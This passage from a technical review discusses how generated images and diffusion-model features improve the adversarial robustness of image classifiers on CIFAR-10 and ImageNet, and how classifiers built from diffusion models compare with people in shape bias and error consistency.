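Networks trained only on generated images often do badly on photographs, so it may seem odd that such images help here. The main reason is that they usually add to real photographs instead of replacing them. Training minimises a mixture,

α × (adversarial loss on photographs) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss on generated images),

where α is the share of photographs. The photographs supply realistic examples, and each generated image gives the network another place where small changes shouldn't alter its answer.

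Gowal and colleagues tested this with very poor images, coloured blurs drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of each class's training pixels. Training on a mixture of 80% photographs and 20% blurs still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Robust accuracy fell when blurs made up more than half of the mixture.

They also proved that, for a network of unlimited capacity, the generator doesn't have to match the real distribution. Three conditions are enough:

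- The classifier that labels the generated images is right on all realistic images.
- The generator doesn't produce slightly perturbed images that fool this classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, however small.

A network with unlimited capacity can learn the right answer for every image, so it doesn't matter if blurry images are far too common. A real network can waste some of its limited capacity on blurry images, so better images still help. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5, FID worsened from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. That was still above the 54.37% achieved without generated images.

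FID is only a rough guide to which images help most. In the 2021 study, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but training on its images led to lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%).

On CIFAR-10, generated images can even replace the photographs in training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than Wang and colleagues had achieved with a mixture of real and generated images. The generator, however, had learned from real photographs. Diffusion models also imitate CIFAR-10's small pictures very closely, so the result is weak evidence about larger and more varied photographs.

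### Some of the remaining errors are not errors

Using more data and larger networks gives slowly diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from hundreds of training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images.

To find out why, the research team had three of its members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test photographs that its best network got wrong. The team then applied a rule based on these labels and the people's confidence, and counted 727 photographs as no longer clearly showing their original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. If people labelled all the other attacked photographs correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

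The study is small and its judges were familiar with the project, but it weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter the label a person would give. The assumption may hold for an ordinary network, which a faint pattern can fool, but an attack on a highly robust network may have to add part of another object to the image. Excluding the 727 doubtful images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

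### Using a diffusion model's internal features

Besides finished images, a diffusion model can provide features, which are lists of numbers that its inner layers produce to describe an image while removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to the adversarial training loss that rewards a classifier for having features similar to the diffusion model's. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

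The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet photographs with pixel changes of up to 4/255. The third and fifth columns include 4 million generated images in training:

| Classifier | Adversarial training alone | With generated images | With diffusion features | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 54.34% | 51.77% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 52.95% | 55.53% |

Diffusion models' generated images and features complement each other, although the images contributed more. Using both also raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 71.91% to 76.30%. On CIFAR-10, adding the features to training with 50 million generated images raised a transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%, for changes of up to 8/255. This is below Bartoldson and colleagues' record, which used six times as many generated images.

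Learning to generate images seems to matter, not just training on noisy ones. When Huang and colleagues instead used features from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without added features.

All these gains concern photographs with small perturbations, not images like those in ImageNet-D or NatADiff's tigers.

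### Classifiers built on diffusion models

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tried to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. They left a diffusion model unchanged, added noise to each photograph, and trained only a small classifier on the model's internal features. On ImageNet, one version labelled 74.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 39.0% after a ten-step PGD attack. A simpler version labelled 61.9% of unaltered photographs correctly and 46.3% after the attack.

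Their CIFAR-10 results are much less reliable. Several versions fell to 4% or 5% under AutoAttack. The best scored 56%, but only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks that AutoAttack includes. A photograph counts as surviving AutoAttack only if it survives every attack in the set, so the AutoAttack score should never be higher than the APGD score. The random noise that the method adds to each photograph may have misled the attacks, or the two tests may have used different photographs. Huang and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the noise. Yagoda and colleagues rank their method below the best adversarially trained classifiers and present it as an alternative that needs less computation.

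A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. The procedure adds noise to an image, and the model tries to remove it once for each possible label. The procedure then picks the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original. If the image shows a bench, the label "bench" should help the model restore it better than "swimming trunks". This is slow, because a choice among 1,000 classes needs at least 1,000 reconstructions.

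Classifiers made from image generators rely on shape much more than ordinary classifiers do, most of which favour texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 93% for a classifier made from Stable Diffusion and 99% for one made from Imagen, compared with an average of 96% for people.

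A classifier that relies on the same cue as people may still make different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures the overlap in mistakes with error consistency, the agreement between two observers beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For example, if a person and a classifier are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 means they always fail on the same images.

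Among four ordinary networks tested on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. Even the best network's errors had little in common with people's. Huang and colleagues cite work that found high error consistency with people for classifiers made from diffusion models. Such classifiers are therefore promising for images like the bench in the pool, which people rarely get wrong, but pictures with swapped textures test classifiers differently from these images.

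A classifier built from an image generator may repeat the generator's mistakes when tested on generated images. If Stable Diffusion draws a Norwich terrier whenever someone asks for a Norfolk terrier, a classifier built from it would probably mislabel the picture as a Norfolk terrier, because that label helps the model reconstruct it. A fair test would need human labels, and preferably images from an unrelated generator.
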